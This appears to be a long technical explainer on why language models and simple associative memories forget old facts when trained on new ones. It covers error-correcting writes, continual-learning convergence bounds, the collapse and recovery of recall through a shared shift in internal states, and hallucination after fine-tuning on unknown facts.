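### When the keys share a common part

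The additive rule does so well here because random overlaps are small and cancel. Real keys share a common part, which changes the result. Suppose every pair of keys overlaps by 0.5. In the additive memory, each fact then adds half its value to the output for every other key. A wrong answer shared by three other facts scores 1.5 and beats a correct answer that scores 1.

The error-correcting rule also lets new facts override old ones. An old fact's signal drops from 1 to about 0.5 within a few writes, then fades slowly. The latest write always adds half of its own value to the output for the old question. After a thousand writes, the old answer scores about 0.3 and the newest fact's answer scores 0.5, so the memory returns the newest fact's answer to old questions.

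Smaller writes help in this case. If each write goes only halfway to the new value, the newest answer scores 0.25 on the old question, and the old answer still scores about 0.39 after a thousand writes.

### Early stopping and cross-entropy

Language-model training rarely drives the error on a fact to zero before moving on, so its writes are partial. A penalty on changing the weights also makes writes partial. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image recognition, minimizes the squared error plus $\|\Delta W\|^2/\lambda$, which multiplies the error-correcting write by λ/(1 + λ).

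With random keys again, an old fact stored at full strength survives about 5,400 half-writes, compared with 2,200 full writes. Each new fact still gets the right answer, with a score of about 0.5 against less than 0.1 for any wrong one. Memory lasts longest when each fact is written only about 2% of the way. The memory then answers correctly for roughly the last 27,000 facts, which is the additive memory's 72,000 divided by e ≈ 2.72. But a real training run would not stop at 2%, because scores of 0.02 leave the probability of the right answer barely above chance and the cross-entropy would still be high. Small writes also make it slow to correct an outdated fact. In the idealized memory of *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, the number of writes needed to replace an old value grows roughly as 1/η.

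Cross-entropy reduces the erasure in another way. Squared error penalizes any deviation from the exact value, so the error-correcting rule deletes everything else the memory returns for the new key, including traces too faint to affect any answer. A cross-entropy step subtracts answers only in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so it behaves like something between the additive and error-correcting rules. It is nearly additive if the model spreads its prediction over a thousand answers, and closer to error-correcting if the model confidently gives an old fact's answer.

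### Memories that forget gradually

Physicists studied this trade-off in 1986. Nadal and colleagues described networks that work like palimpsests, the reused parchments on which new writing covers old, and Parisi obtained the same behavior by limiting the strength of each connection. *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026) compares this limit with the additive rule in a Hopfield network, a memory that completes patterns from partial cues. Under the additive rule, a large network recalls its patterns until their number reaches about 0.138 times the number of neurons, and beyond that it recalls none. With limited connections, it can recall a fraction of its patterns at any load. (The critical number is much smaller than 72,000 because the network must reproduce a whole pattern, not choose from a list.)

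An error-correcting memory is also a palimpsest, since it always keeps the most recent facts and loses the oldest. Some language models use one to hold the text they are processing. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes how new writes overwrite old ones along the key directions they share once such a memory is over capacity. The paper's remedy is a small separate store that holds exact copies of the items that produced the largest writes.

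### Why going back to old facts works

So far, each fact has been written to the memory once. Alternating writes of the Paris and Rome facts under the error-correcting rule raises the French margin, measured after each Italian write, from 0.04 to 0.65 and then to 0.88. Each write multiplies the error by 0.6, the key overlap.

The reason is geometric. Suppose some matrix $W^*$ stores all the facts exactly. An error-correcting write moves W to the nearest point of the flat set of matrices that store the current fact. $W^*$ lies in that set too, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

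$$\|W_{\text{new}} - W^*\|^2 = \|W_{\text{old}} - W^*\|^2 - \|v - W_{\text{old}}k\|^2 .$$

Every write brings the memory closer to $W^*$, and the squared distance falls by the squared error that the write corrects. The squared errors over all of training therefore sum to at most the initial squared distance. If training keeps returning to the same facts, the errors must shrink towards zero. If no $W^*$ exists, the argument fails, and the writes can undo one another indefinitely.

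Evron and colleagues used this geometry in 2022 to study *continual linear regression*, in which a linear model learns a series of tasks, each to convergence. A task can be a single fact or a batch of facts. They define forgetting as the average squared error on all tasks seen so far, and they assume that a single weight vector of length at most one solves every task. The amount of forgetting depends heavily on the order of the tasks.

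If the model sees each task once, in the worst order, forgetting can be almost total. In the example that shows this, each task is similar to the next, so the weights barely move toward a solution that fits all the tasks, and the last task is almost perpendicular to most of the earlier ones. When T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, forgetting after k steps is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and also at most about $T^2 d/k$. In the worst case, it is at least $T^2/(65k)$.

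Random order does better. An earlier bound for it was proportional to d/k, where d is the number of dimensions, so it is of little use for very large models. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, treated each task as a single step of stochastic gradient descent and obtained a rate of $1/k^{1/4}$, which doesn't depend on d. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved this to about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, reached the best possible rate, 1/k, with a proof that ChatGPT generated by building on an idea from Gemini. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a more general proof that also covers partial writes.

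| Order of tasks | Forgetting after k tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each once, worst order | can be almost total | Evron and colleagues (2022) |
| Fixed cycle of T tasks | at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and about $T^2 d/k$ | Evron and colleagues (2022) |
| Random, repeats allowed | at most 10/k | Schliserman and Koren |
| Random, each once | at most about $1/k^{1/4}$ and d/k | Evron and colleagues (2025) |

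The papers differ by a factor of two in how they define the error, so their constants are only roughly comparable.

For single facts in a fixed cycle, the bound can take the actual key overlaps into account. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, study an algorithm from 1937 that solves a system of linear equations by correcting one equation at a time, which is what the error-correcting rule does. With unit keys, the total squared error after k full cycles is at most

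$$\frac{(r-1)\,\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}^2}{k}\,\|W_0 - W^*\|^2,$$

where r is the number of linearly independent keys and $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between keys i and j. Perpendicular keys need only one cycle. As in the forgetting law of Kaplan and colleagues, the damage depends on a sum of squared overlaps.

Similar results hold for classification. If training minimizes cross-entropy with a very weak penalty on changing the weights, each task moves a linear model to the nearest weights that give all its examples a large enough margin. Schliserman and Koren prove a forgetting bound for this case that is weaker than 1/k by a factor of log² k. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) shows that training in a class of deep networks also approaches a series of such moves as the penalty goes to zero. But the sets of suitable weights are generally curved for these networks,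 so Pythagoras' theorem no longer guarantees that each write brings the weights closer to a joint solution.

### What the bounds mean for unrelated facts

The 10/k bound of Schliserman and Koren holds even if the tasks come from such a large pool that hardly any of them is drawn twice. It is compatible with the calculation above, in which facts with random keys fade steadily after a single presentation, because the two make different assumptions about the joint solution $W^*$. For unit keys and an initially empty memory, the full bound is $10\,\|W^*\|^2/k$, which equals 10/k only if $W^*$ has length one. For k unrelated random facts, the squared length of $W^*$ averages at least k, because the earlier facts don't help to predict the next one. The bound then averages at least 10, whereas an empty memory has an error of only 0.5 in the same units.

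These theorems show that forgetting fades when the tasks are samples of one underlying rule. One example in the 2022 paper is a pedestrian detector trained in one country after another. A list of invented towns and their countries has no such rule. The assumption that a joint solution of limited length exists also explains why, in that paper, one pass over two tasks causes the most forgetting when their overlap is intermediate and little when it is very large. Such a solution has to give nearly identical keys nearly identical answers, but two towns with similar names can be in different countries.

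Revisiting still works for unrelated facts if a joint solution exists. With n facts in random order, $\|W^*\|^2$ stays fixed while k grows, so the bound falls towards zero, though getting close to zero may take many passes.

Replaying old facts also helps language models retain them. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote batches of facts one after another into models that store each weight in 4 bits. After five later batches, retention of the first was 19.3%. Replaying a sample of the earlier material with each new batch raised it to 84.8%. The paper also reports that the room for new facts decays geometrically, with each batch using up a roughly constant fraction of what the previous one left. That fraction was between 15% and 22% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but it grew in one with 8 billion. The decay in room doesn't tell us whether recall of old facts falls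 exponentially.

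## Why can recall of old facts collapse early in fine-tuning and then return?

In the memories described so far, a lost fact reliably comes back only if training includes it again. In some language models, however, recall of old facts collapses early in fine-tuning, before the models have learned much about the new facts, and then partly returns even though the old facts never reappear in the training data.

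### A collapse that comes before the learning

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies the collapse in a small model trained only on made-up biographies. Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. Every sentence gives the name and the attribute before the attribute's value, so the probability the model assigns to that value measures how well it recalls the fact. For each person, the researchers kept five of the 25 phrasings of each attribute for testing, so a model could not do well just by memorizing sentences.

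They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on 64,000 of these people and then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 16,000 new ones. Within the first few hundred steps, the cross-entropy on the original people rose almost to the level of a model that predicts answers only from how common they are. The fine-tuned model still got some old answers right. Over the same steps it learned very little about the new people, and the collapse was worse when there were more new people. Replaying old biographies reduced how much the model eventually forgot but not the initial drop in recall.

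Before fine-tuning, the model gave confident wrong answers about the new people, whom it had never seen. Its cross-entropy on them was higher than if it had guessed from the frequencies of the answers. Confident mistakes like these lead to large gradient updates.

Fine-tuning on people from the original training data did not cause this collapse. Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model recalled facts about the frequent people well and got about half of the answers right for the others. Fine-tuning on the less frequent people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%, without a sudden drop. The collapse therefore depends on the facts being new, not just on further training.

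Zucchet and colleagues found that the model's attention to names and to the surrounding text barely changed during fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that recall collapses because new names disrupt attention. If they did, the model would no longer attend to the name when producing the answer, so it would look up old facts with the wrong key even though they were still in the weights.

They also reproduced the collapse in a network without attention, which had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it lost the old pairs quickly and learned the new ones more slowly, as the transformer had. An ordinary associative memory is therefore enough to produce a collapse.

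In some further runs, the researchers switched training from one group of people to another. At low learning rates, performance on an earlier group sometimes dropped and then improved without replay. They called this intriguing but did not explain it.

### Recovery without replay

Earlier studies found similar rebounds. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, damaged a small network's memory and then trained it on unrelated associations, which briefly improved recall of the original ones in 63% of runs. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step and found a sharp drop and recovery at the start of each new task, which they named the stability gap. But they used training methods that replay old examples or otherwise protect old knowledge, which are an obvious source of the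 recovery.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet, describes a setting in which recall rebounds without any such help. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, then gave the 2,000 people in group A answers from the first half and the 2,000 in group B answers from the second. An eight-layer, attention-only transformer learned both groups perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

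When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When they all came from the second half, recall of group B stayed mostly intact at first, while recall of group A went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** Recall fell to 12% within about 50 steps, well before the model had learned all the new facts.
- **Recovery.** Recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
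- **Erosion.** Recall then declined slowly and did not come back. After 1,200 steps it was 29%.

A version of the transformer with feed-forward blocks did better. Its recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

When the attention-only model's recall of group A's facts was at its lowest, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in group A's half for 86% of those facts. Recall had collapsed because answers from the other half had overtaken all of group A's answers at once, not because the model had confused the people in group A with one another.

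### How old facts move together

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal memory in which the key of fact i is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

Here μ is a unit vector common to all keys, $e_i$ is a random unit vector specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the common part could come from the wording shared by all questions about an employer, and the individual part from the person's name.

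The memory has two weight matrices with a normalization step between them. The first matrix turns the key into an internal state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. Normalization rescales this state to a fixed length, $\sqrt d$, and the second matrix turns the result into a score for each answer. Transformers contain similar normalization steps. In the simulations, d is 128 and α is 0.5. Group A, group B and the set of new facts each contain 128 facts. The 32 possible answers are split into two halves of 16, and all the new answers come from group B's half.

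A training step on the new facts changes $W_1$, and therefore the states of old facts too. Write $\delta_b$ for the gradient of new fact b's cross-entropy with respect to its state $h_b$. Each fact's write is again an outer product with its key, so with n new facts and very small steps, the matrix changes at the rate

$$\dot W_1 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \delta_b k_b^\top ,$$

where the dot means the rate of change over training. Multiplying by the key of an old fact a gives the movement of its state:

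$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b .$$

Each push is proportional to the key overlap, as in a single matrix, but here nearly all the overlaps are the same. The shared parts of two keys contribute α, and the random parts contribute only a small amount of either sign. With d = 128 and α = 0.5, the overlaps are 0.5 give or take about 0.08. Replacing each of them by α leaves

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

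where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the new facts' errors. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact we look at, so all the old states move in the same direction at the same speed. This movement is the *common shift*. In the simulations, the approximation stayed within 16% of the exact update until the end of the collapse.

The common shift is large only if the errors on the new facts share a component that survives averaging, as they do at the start of fine-tuning. The model spreads its predictions for the new keys over both halves of the answers, but all the correct answers are in the second half, so every error includes a push from the first half to the second. The rest of each error depends on which answer within the half is correct, so it differs from fact to fact and mostly cancels.

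This also explains why recall of old facts collapses before the model learns the new ones. A new fact's own error enters its state with a weight of 1/n, here 1/128, while the average error enters every state with a weight of α = 0.5, 64 times as large. The model therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns which answer belongs to which key.

For the old facts, the shift raises the score of every answer in the second half. Group A's correct answers are in the first half, so second-half answers outscore them. The scores of Group B's correct answers rise along with those of their closest competitors, so their margins change much less.

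### Why the shift grows and then shrinks

So far this accounts for the collapse but not for the recovery, which depends on the normalization step. Because normalization fixes the total length of a state, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of a new fact's individual part, and suppose that both are the same for all new facts. Palit and colleagues derive

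$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} .$$

The two γ terms are averages over the new facts. The shared margin $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how far the direction of the shift favors the correct answers over the model's current predictions, and the individual margin $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. (Both compare the correct answer with the probability-weighted average of all answers, not with its strongest competitor.)

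At first s is zero, so only the shared margin matters. This margin is positive because shifting the predictions towards the second half brings them closer to the correct answers. Once the predictions are in that half, the shift cannot improve them further, and the shared margin falls to nearly zero.

By then the individual margin determines how the shift changes. This margin is still negative because the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. The shift keeps growing because a longer shift shrinks the individual parts, which makes the model less confident in its mistakes and lowers the cross-entropy. Once the model has learned the individual facts, the margin becomes positive. The shift now weakens correct predictions, so gradient descent reduces it. The old facts share the same key component, so the shift shrinks for them too.

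To illustrate both effects, suppose each score is four times the matching component of a state of length one. A new fact has two candidate answers, both in the second half, so the shift favors neither over the other. An old fact from group A has its correct answer in the first half, and the shift favors a competing answer in the second half.

| Length of the shift, compared with the individual part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
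|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of a new fact whose individual part points to the wrong answer | 4.02 | 2.89 | 1.94 |
| Cross-entropy of a new fact whose individual part points to the right answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Margin of an old fact from group A | 4.00 | 0.00 | −1.79 |

A longer shift reduces the error on the new fact until the model recalls that fact correctly, after which a shorter shift reduces the error. As the shift grows and then shrinks, the old fact's margin goes from positive to negative and back, so recall of the old fact fails and then returns.

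The shift doesn't disappear completely, because the force that reduces it weakens as the errors on the new facts approach zero. The second matrix also becomes biased towards the new answers, and normalization doesn't reverse this bias. When Palit and colleagues kept this matrix fixed during fine-tuning, recall of group A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

A more detailed version of the equation does not assume that all new facts are alike. Given the margins measured during training, it predicted the length of the shift to within 1% of the measured length's range. This confirms how the shift depends on the margins, but the equation cannot predict the margins themselves.

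### Removing one ingredient at a time

The full pattern requires all three ingredients. When the keys share less, the common shift grows more slowly, and recall declines gradually instead of collapsing. When α = 0, there is no common shift.

When the new answers come from both halves, forgetting is again gradual. The old states still move together, almost as far as before, but the movement favors neither half. The push on group A's scores towards the second half is a tenth as strong. Old states can therefore move a long way without much loss of recall if the direction is harmless.

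Without normalization, or with ReLU in its place, group A collapses and never recovers. The individual margin drops out of the equation, leaving $\dot s = \alpha\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift.

### The part that does not come back

The common shift is the average movement of the old states, but each state also moves in its own way. This *fact-specific drift* comes from the small differences between key overlaps that the approximation above ignored. Kaplan and colleagues treat this kind of interference as a main driver of forgetting, whereas in the minimal memory it accounts only for the slow erosion. Nothing reverses the drift, so it accumulates as long as the new facts produce errors.

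The drift pulls an old fact towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. When the memory gets a fact from group A wrong, it returns the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. The drift also harms recall of group B, which declines throughout fine-tuning even though the common shift hardly affects it.

Removing from $W_1$ the part of the update that acts on the shared key component μ separates the two kinds of movement. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall of group A from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, and drift accounted for the remaining 9% loss.

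Blocking that part of the update at every training step prevented the collapse entirely, and the memory still learned the new facts. But it did not reduce the lasting loss of old facts. After 5,000 steps, recall of the old facts was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes fast suppression of a model's behavior from slow drift in its representations. Part of its analysis keeps the representations fixed and trains only the output layer.

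### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

In the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured the common shift as the average change in the final internal states of group A's facts about the same attribute. This shift grew quickly, peaked around when recall was lowest, and then partly shrank. The fact-specific drift grew more slowly but eventually exceeded the common shift.

This correlation does not establish that the shift causes the collapse, so they also removed the shift. For each attribute, they averaged the change in scores over all the old facts in group A and subtracted that average from every fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. In the version with feed-forward blocks, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

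The opposite experiment, which kept only the average change, produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than in the actual model. The shift brings the margins of many old facts close to zero, and the drift pushes them below zero. Drift alone did not cause a collapse in either model.

The timing also fits the explanation. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, recall of the old facts reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. Recovery therefore depends on how much the model has learned rather than on the number of steps. But the percentage changes with the size of the new set. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model had learned 89% of the new facts before recall of the old ones began to return. In the minimal memory, the shift peaked in all of these cases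 when the individual margin became positive, so that margin is a better guide than accuracy to when recovery begins.

Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, which the equation does not explain because it assumes infinitely small steps.

Palit and colleagues also restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning, to find which weights account for the shift. In the attention-only model, 84% of the shift came from the weights that determine what attention copies from one position to another, and 11% from those that determine which positions it attends to. When the model had feed-forward blocks, those blocks accounted for about half of the shift and the copying weights for the other half. These results agree with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues observed. They also show that the collapse doesn't require feed-forward memories and that any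 weights that store associations can contribute to the shift.

### Removing one direction from OLMo 2 1B

A pretrained language model is a harder test, because nobody designed its keys to share a component. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked 422 old ones, such as products' manufacturers and people's citizenships. In some runs, the model learned randomly assigned real employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for 250 or 1,000 invented people. In others, it learned the manufacturers of 1,415 real products that it had not known. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

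Recall of the old facts rose at first from 87% to about 93%. For most of the old facts it initially missed, the model already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer, and only continuations that were not answers ranked higher. Fine-tuning on documents that state facts made answers in general more likely, which raised recall. Recall of the old facts then fell with both kinds of new facts.

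Old facts in a real model are worded in many ways, so there is no obvious set of states to average. The researchers edited the weights instead. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered by size, whose directions are perpendicular to one another. If all the new facts make the same write at first, that write should dominate the update and appear as its largest outer product. At several points in training, the researchers removed this outer product from the update to each of the 112 weight matrices in the transformer's blocks and tested the edited model. Training continued from the unedited weights.

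| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people (250) | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people (250) | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The removed component makes up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. Removing a random outer product of the same size did not change recall of old facts, so not every change of that size helps. This control does not show whether removing another large part of the update, such as the second-largest component, would also have worked.

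The edit also removes some knowledge of the new facts, so it might just return the model to an earlier point in training. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that knew the same share of the new products. When both knew 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. When both knew 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edited model therefore had a combination of old and new knowledge that ordinary training never reached.

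*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a related result for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve math problems. Shrinking one prominent new direction in each weight matrix reduced forgetting by a third, measured by the loss on pretraining text, while test accuracy fell by 0.1%.

### Why invented people and real products differ

For facts about invented people, recall of the old facts began to return as the model learned the new ones, then later gradually declined. For facts about real products, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model could recall every new fact.

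Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how informative the names are. An invented person's name contains no information about that person's employer or birthplace. The shared direction can move the predictions to the right group of answers but can't help choose among them, so it soon stops being useful. A product's name is often a clue to the kind of company that makes it, as a car model's name is to the carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping to choose the answer. In the equation, the shared margin then stays positive, and the shift settles at a length of $\sigma\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}/\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ instead of falling towards zero.

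On this view, the regularities that make new facts easier to learn also keep the model from retrieving the old ones. The edit supports part of this explanation, since it restored recall of many old facts that ordinary training on products never recovered.

Even after recovering, the model that learned about 250 invented people recalled fewer old facts than the one that learned about products (38% versus 55% after 400 steps). Learning about the invented people had caused a much deeper collapse, and the recovery made up for only part of it. With 1,000 invented people, the collapse was even deeper and lasted longer.

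The two sets of new facts differ in other ways besides how informative the names are. One set has four attributes and the other has one. The invented people share 66 possible answers, whereas the products have 407 manufacturers. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could matter. Shuffling the manufacturers among the products would be a more direct test, because it would break the link between names and answers while keeping both the same.

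### Where the explanation may not reach

Palit and colleagues describe their minimal memory as deliberately extreme. They expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, though the collapse may be more general. They tested only one pretrained model.

Their account also doesn't fully explain the collapse that started this line of work. In the biographies of Zucchet and colleagues, old and new people draw their attributes from the same lists. The later experiments found only slow forgetting in a similar case, where the new answers came from both halves. The earlier model had learned 16 times as many people, and the researchers fine-tuned it on at least twice as many new ones, so the larger scale could be the cause. The small network of Zucchet and colleagues also used ReLU and random keys without a built-in shared part, so a collapse can evidently happen in more than one way.

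Removing a shared direction doesn't always repair the damage, either. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, continued training models on new text, mainly Korean, and measured forgetting as the rise in cross-entropy on other kinds of text, such as English and code. They found that much of the forgetting came from the output vectors of tokens that rarely or never occur in the new text. Freezing the parts of these vectors with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, one of which used OLMo 2 1B.

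The cause is an interaction between the softmax function and the optimizer. Every training step slightly lowers the score of every token except the correct answer, and if a token never occurs, nothing offsets these decreases. Adam, a widely used adaptive optimizer, turns small but consistent gradients into full-sized steps. In the minimal memory, which uses plain gradient descent, the output vectors of group A's answers hardly change, because their gradients shrink once the model stops predicting those answers.

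When Han and colleagues removed the shared part of this drift after training, they reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and only 0.7% in OLMo 2 1B. The rest of the change in the output vectors had come to compensate for the shared part, and removing the rest instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. The successful edit of OLMo 2 1B changed only the blocks below the output vectors. Whether a simple edit can restore old knowledge thus depends on which weights shifted and how far the rest of the model has adapted to the shift.

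## Does fine-tuning on new facts make language models get old ones wrong?

Fine-tuning a language model on facts it did not know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Researchers have found this in several models, but how far accuracy on those questions falls depends heavily on how long training lasts and what the training data contains.

Studies of the effect often call these wrong answers *hallucinations*. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so in their usage a hallucination is a forgotten fact. More often, the word refers to invention, as when a chatbot makes up the life story of a person it knows nothing about. The chatbot has no old fact to forget in that case, and its mistake is answering when it should have declined.

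Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also encourage a model to make up facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on answers to general requests. They varied only the share of factual claims in those answers that the model could already recall. When it could recall all of them, evidence supported 52% of the claims in the biographies it later wrote, compared with about 39% when it could recall half or none. But the model trained only on claims it could recall also declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 when it could recall half the claims and 4 when it could recall none. Much of the improvement may therefore come from declining to write about obscure people. Tests of forgetting avoid this complication by using facts that the model could demonstrably recall before fine-tuning.

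### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The standard experiment is from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). It used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, including birthplaces, capitals and musicians' record labels.

They tested the model's knowledge by asking each question with ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. A fact was *highly known* if the top answer was right under all ten prompts, and *maybe known* if it was right under some but not all of them. It was *weakly known* if only sampled answers were right, and *unknown* if none of the 170 answers was right. About 24% of the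 facts were highly known and 36% were unknown.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers, each with 6,142 questions but a different share of unknown facts. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions. Fine-tuning therefore could not teach the model the test answers, so lower test accuracy meant the model was failing to use facts it had already stored.

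A fact may be classed as "unknown" either because the model has no information about it or because the model strongly favors a wrong answer. When asked where a place called Benedict is, PaLM 2-S suggested Louisiana and New Mexico, but the expected answer was Hubbard County.

### New facts are learned late, and the damage comes with them

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, a model trained without the unknown examples had about the same accuracy. After 50 epochs the model had learned every example, and the larger the share of unknown examples in its training set, the further its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without them.

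The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the two extreme cases, where the training facts were either all unknown or all highly known.

| Test facts | Trained on unknown facts, best point | Trained on unknown facts, 50 epochs | Trained on highly known facts, best point | Trained on highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Highly known | 95.6 | 55.8 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
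| Maybe known | 52.9 | 36.6 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers on the facts it had known best. It lost almost none after equally long training on highly known facts, so the number of epochs alone does not explain the loss. However, because known facts soon produce only small gradients, this comparison cannot show whether the loss came from the newness of the facts or the size of the weight changes.

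The results for the middle categories are harder to reconcile with the forgetting law of Kaplan and colleagues, which predicts the most forgetting for facts with narrow margins. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell by 16 points, compared with 40 points for highly known ones. Gains may have offset some of the losses, because the same training nearly doubled accuracy on weakly known facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to the results of all their runs, measured after each epoch:

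$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here N is the size of the training set, and the other two variables are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, such as who founded a company, the coefficients shrink to 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are can damage answers about founders, but the effect is less than half as large. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. The effect would also be weaker on untrained kinds of question if their keys overlapped less with those of the trained kinds.

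Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but only because the model has not yet learned the new facts. This makes it useful for teaching a format or style when the new facts are incidental, but not for teaching the facts themselves.

Another remedy in the same study was to replace the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and the original answers were kept, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replacement, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at first and 55.6% later, and 61.8% of its answers were correct both times. Its correct answers therefore fell from 36.3% to 34.4% of all test questions, less than half the original loss. But it gave fewer correct answers throughout, because it had also learned to decline questions it could have answered.

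### The same experiment in open models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds: the countries places are in, capitals, the languages of creative works, and the countries those works come from. They measured forgetting on highly known facts that they had held out of training.

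In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, recall of the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. Recall then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them all. In the two larger models, recall ended at about 85% to 86%.

As a control, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same models on the known facts alone. Recall of the held-out facts stayed at about 96% in the smallest model and between 95% and 97% in the others. Learning to answer questions in a set format therefore does not cause the loss. The control used half as many examples, so each epoch had fewer gradient steps, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because Gekhman and colleagues used training sets of equal size.

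Leaving out the unknown facts made the model worse at recalling facts it knew only weakly. In the smallest model, recall of these facts started at around 15% to 17%. Training on highly known facts alone cut it to 4% or 5%, whereas training on the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts makes the model worse at retrieving weakly known ones. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that the model recalled weakly known facts better after long training on difficult facts than after long training on easy ones. A data filter that removes every unfamiliar fact would thus protect the facts the model knows best but might reduce its recall of weakly known ones.

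In the replication, the model kept recalling old facts until it had started learning the new ones, whereas in the synthetic biographies of Zucchet and colleagues, recall of old facts collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. Half of the replication's training examples were known facts of the same four kinds, which may have acted as a form of replay and prevented an early collapse. Replay can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2-S still recalled 95.6% of highly known facts at its best point when it trained on unknown facts alone.

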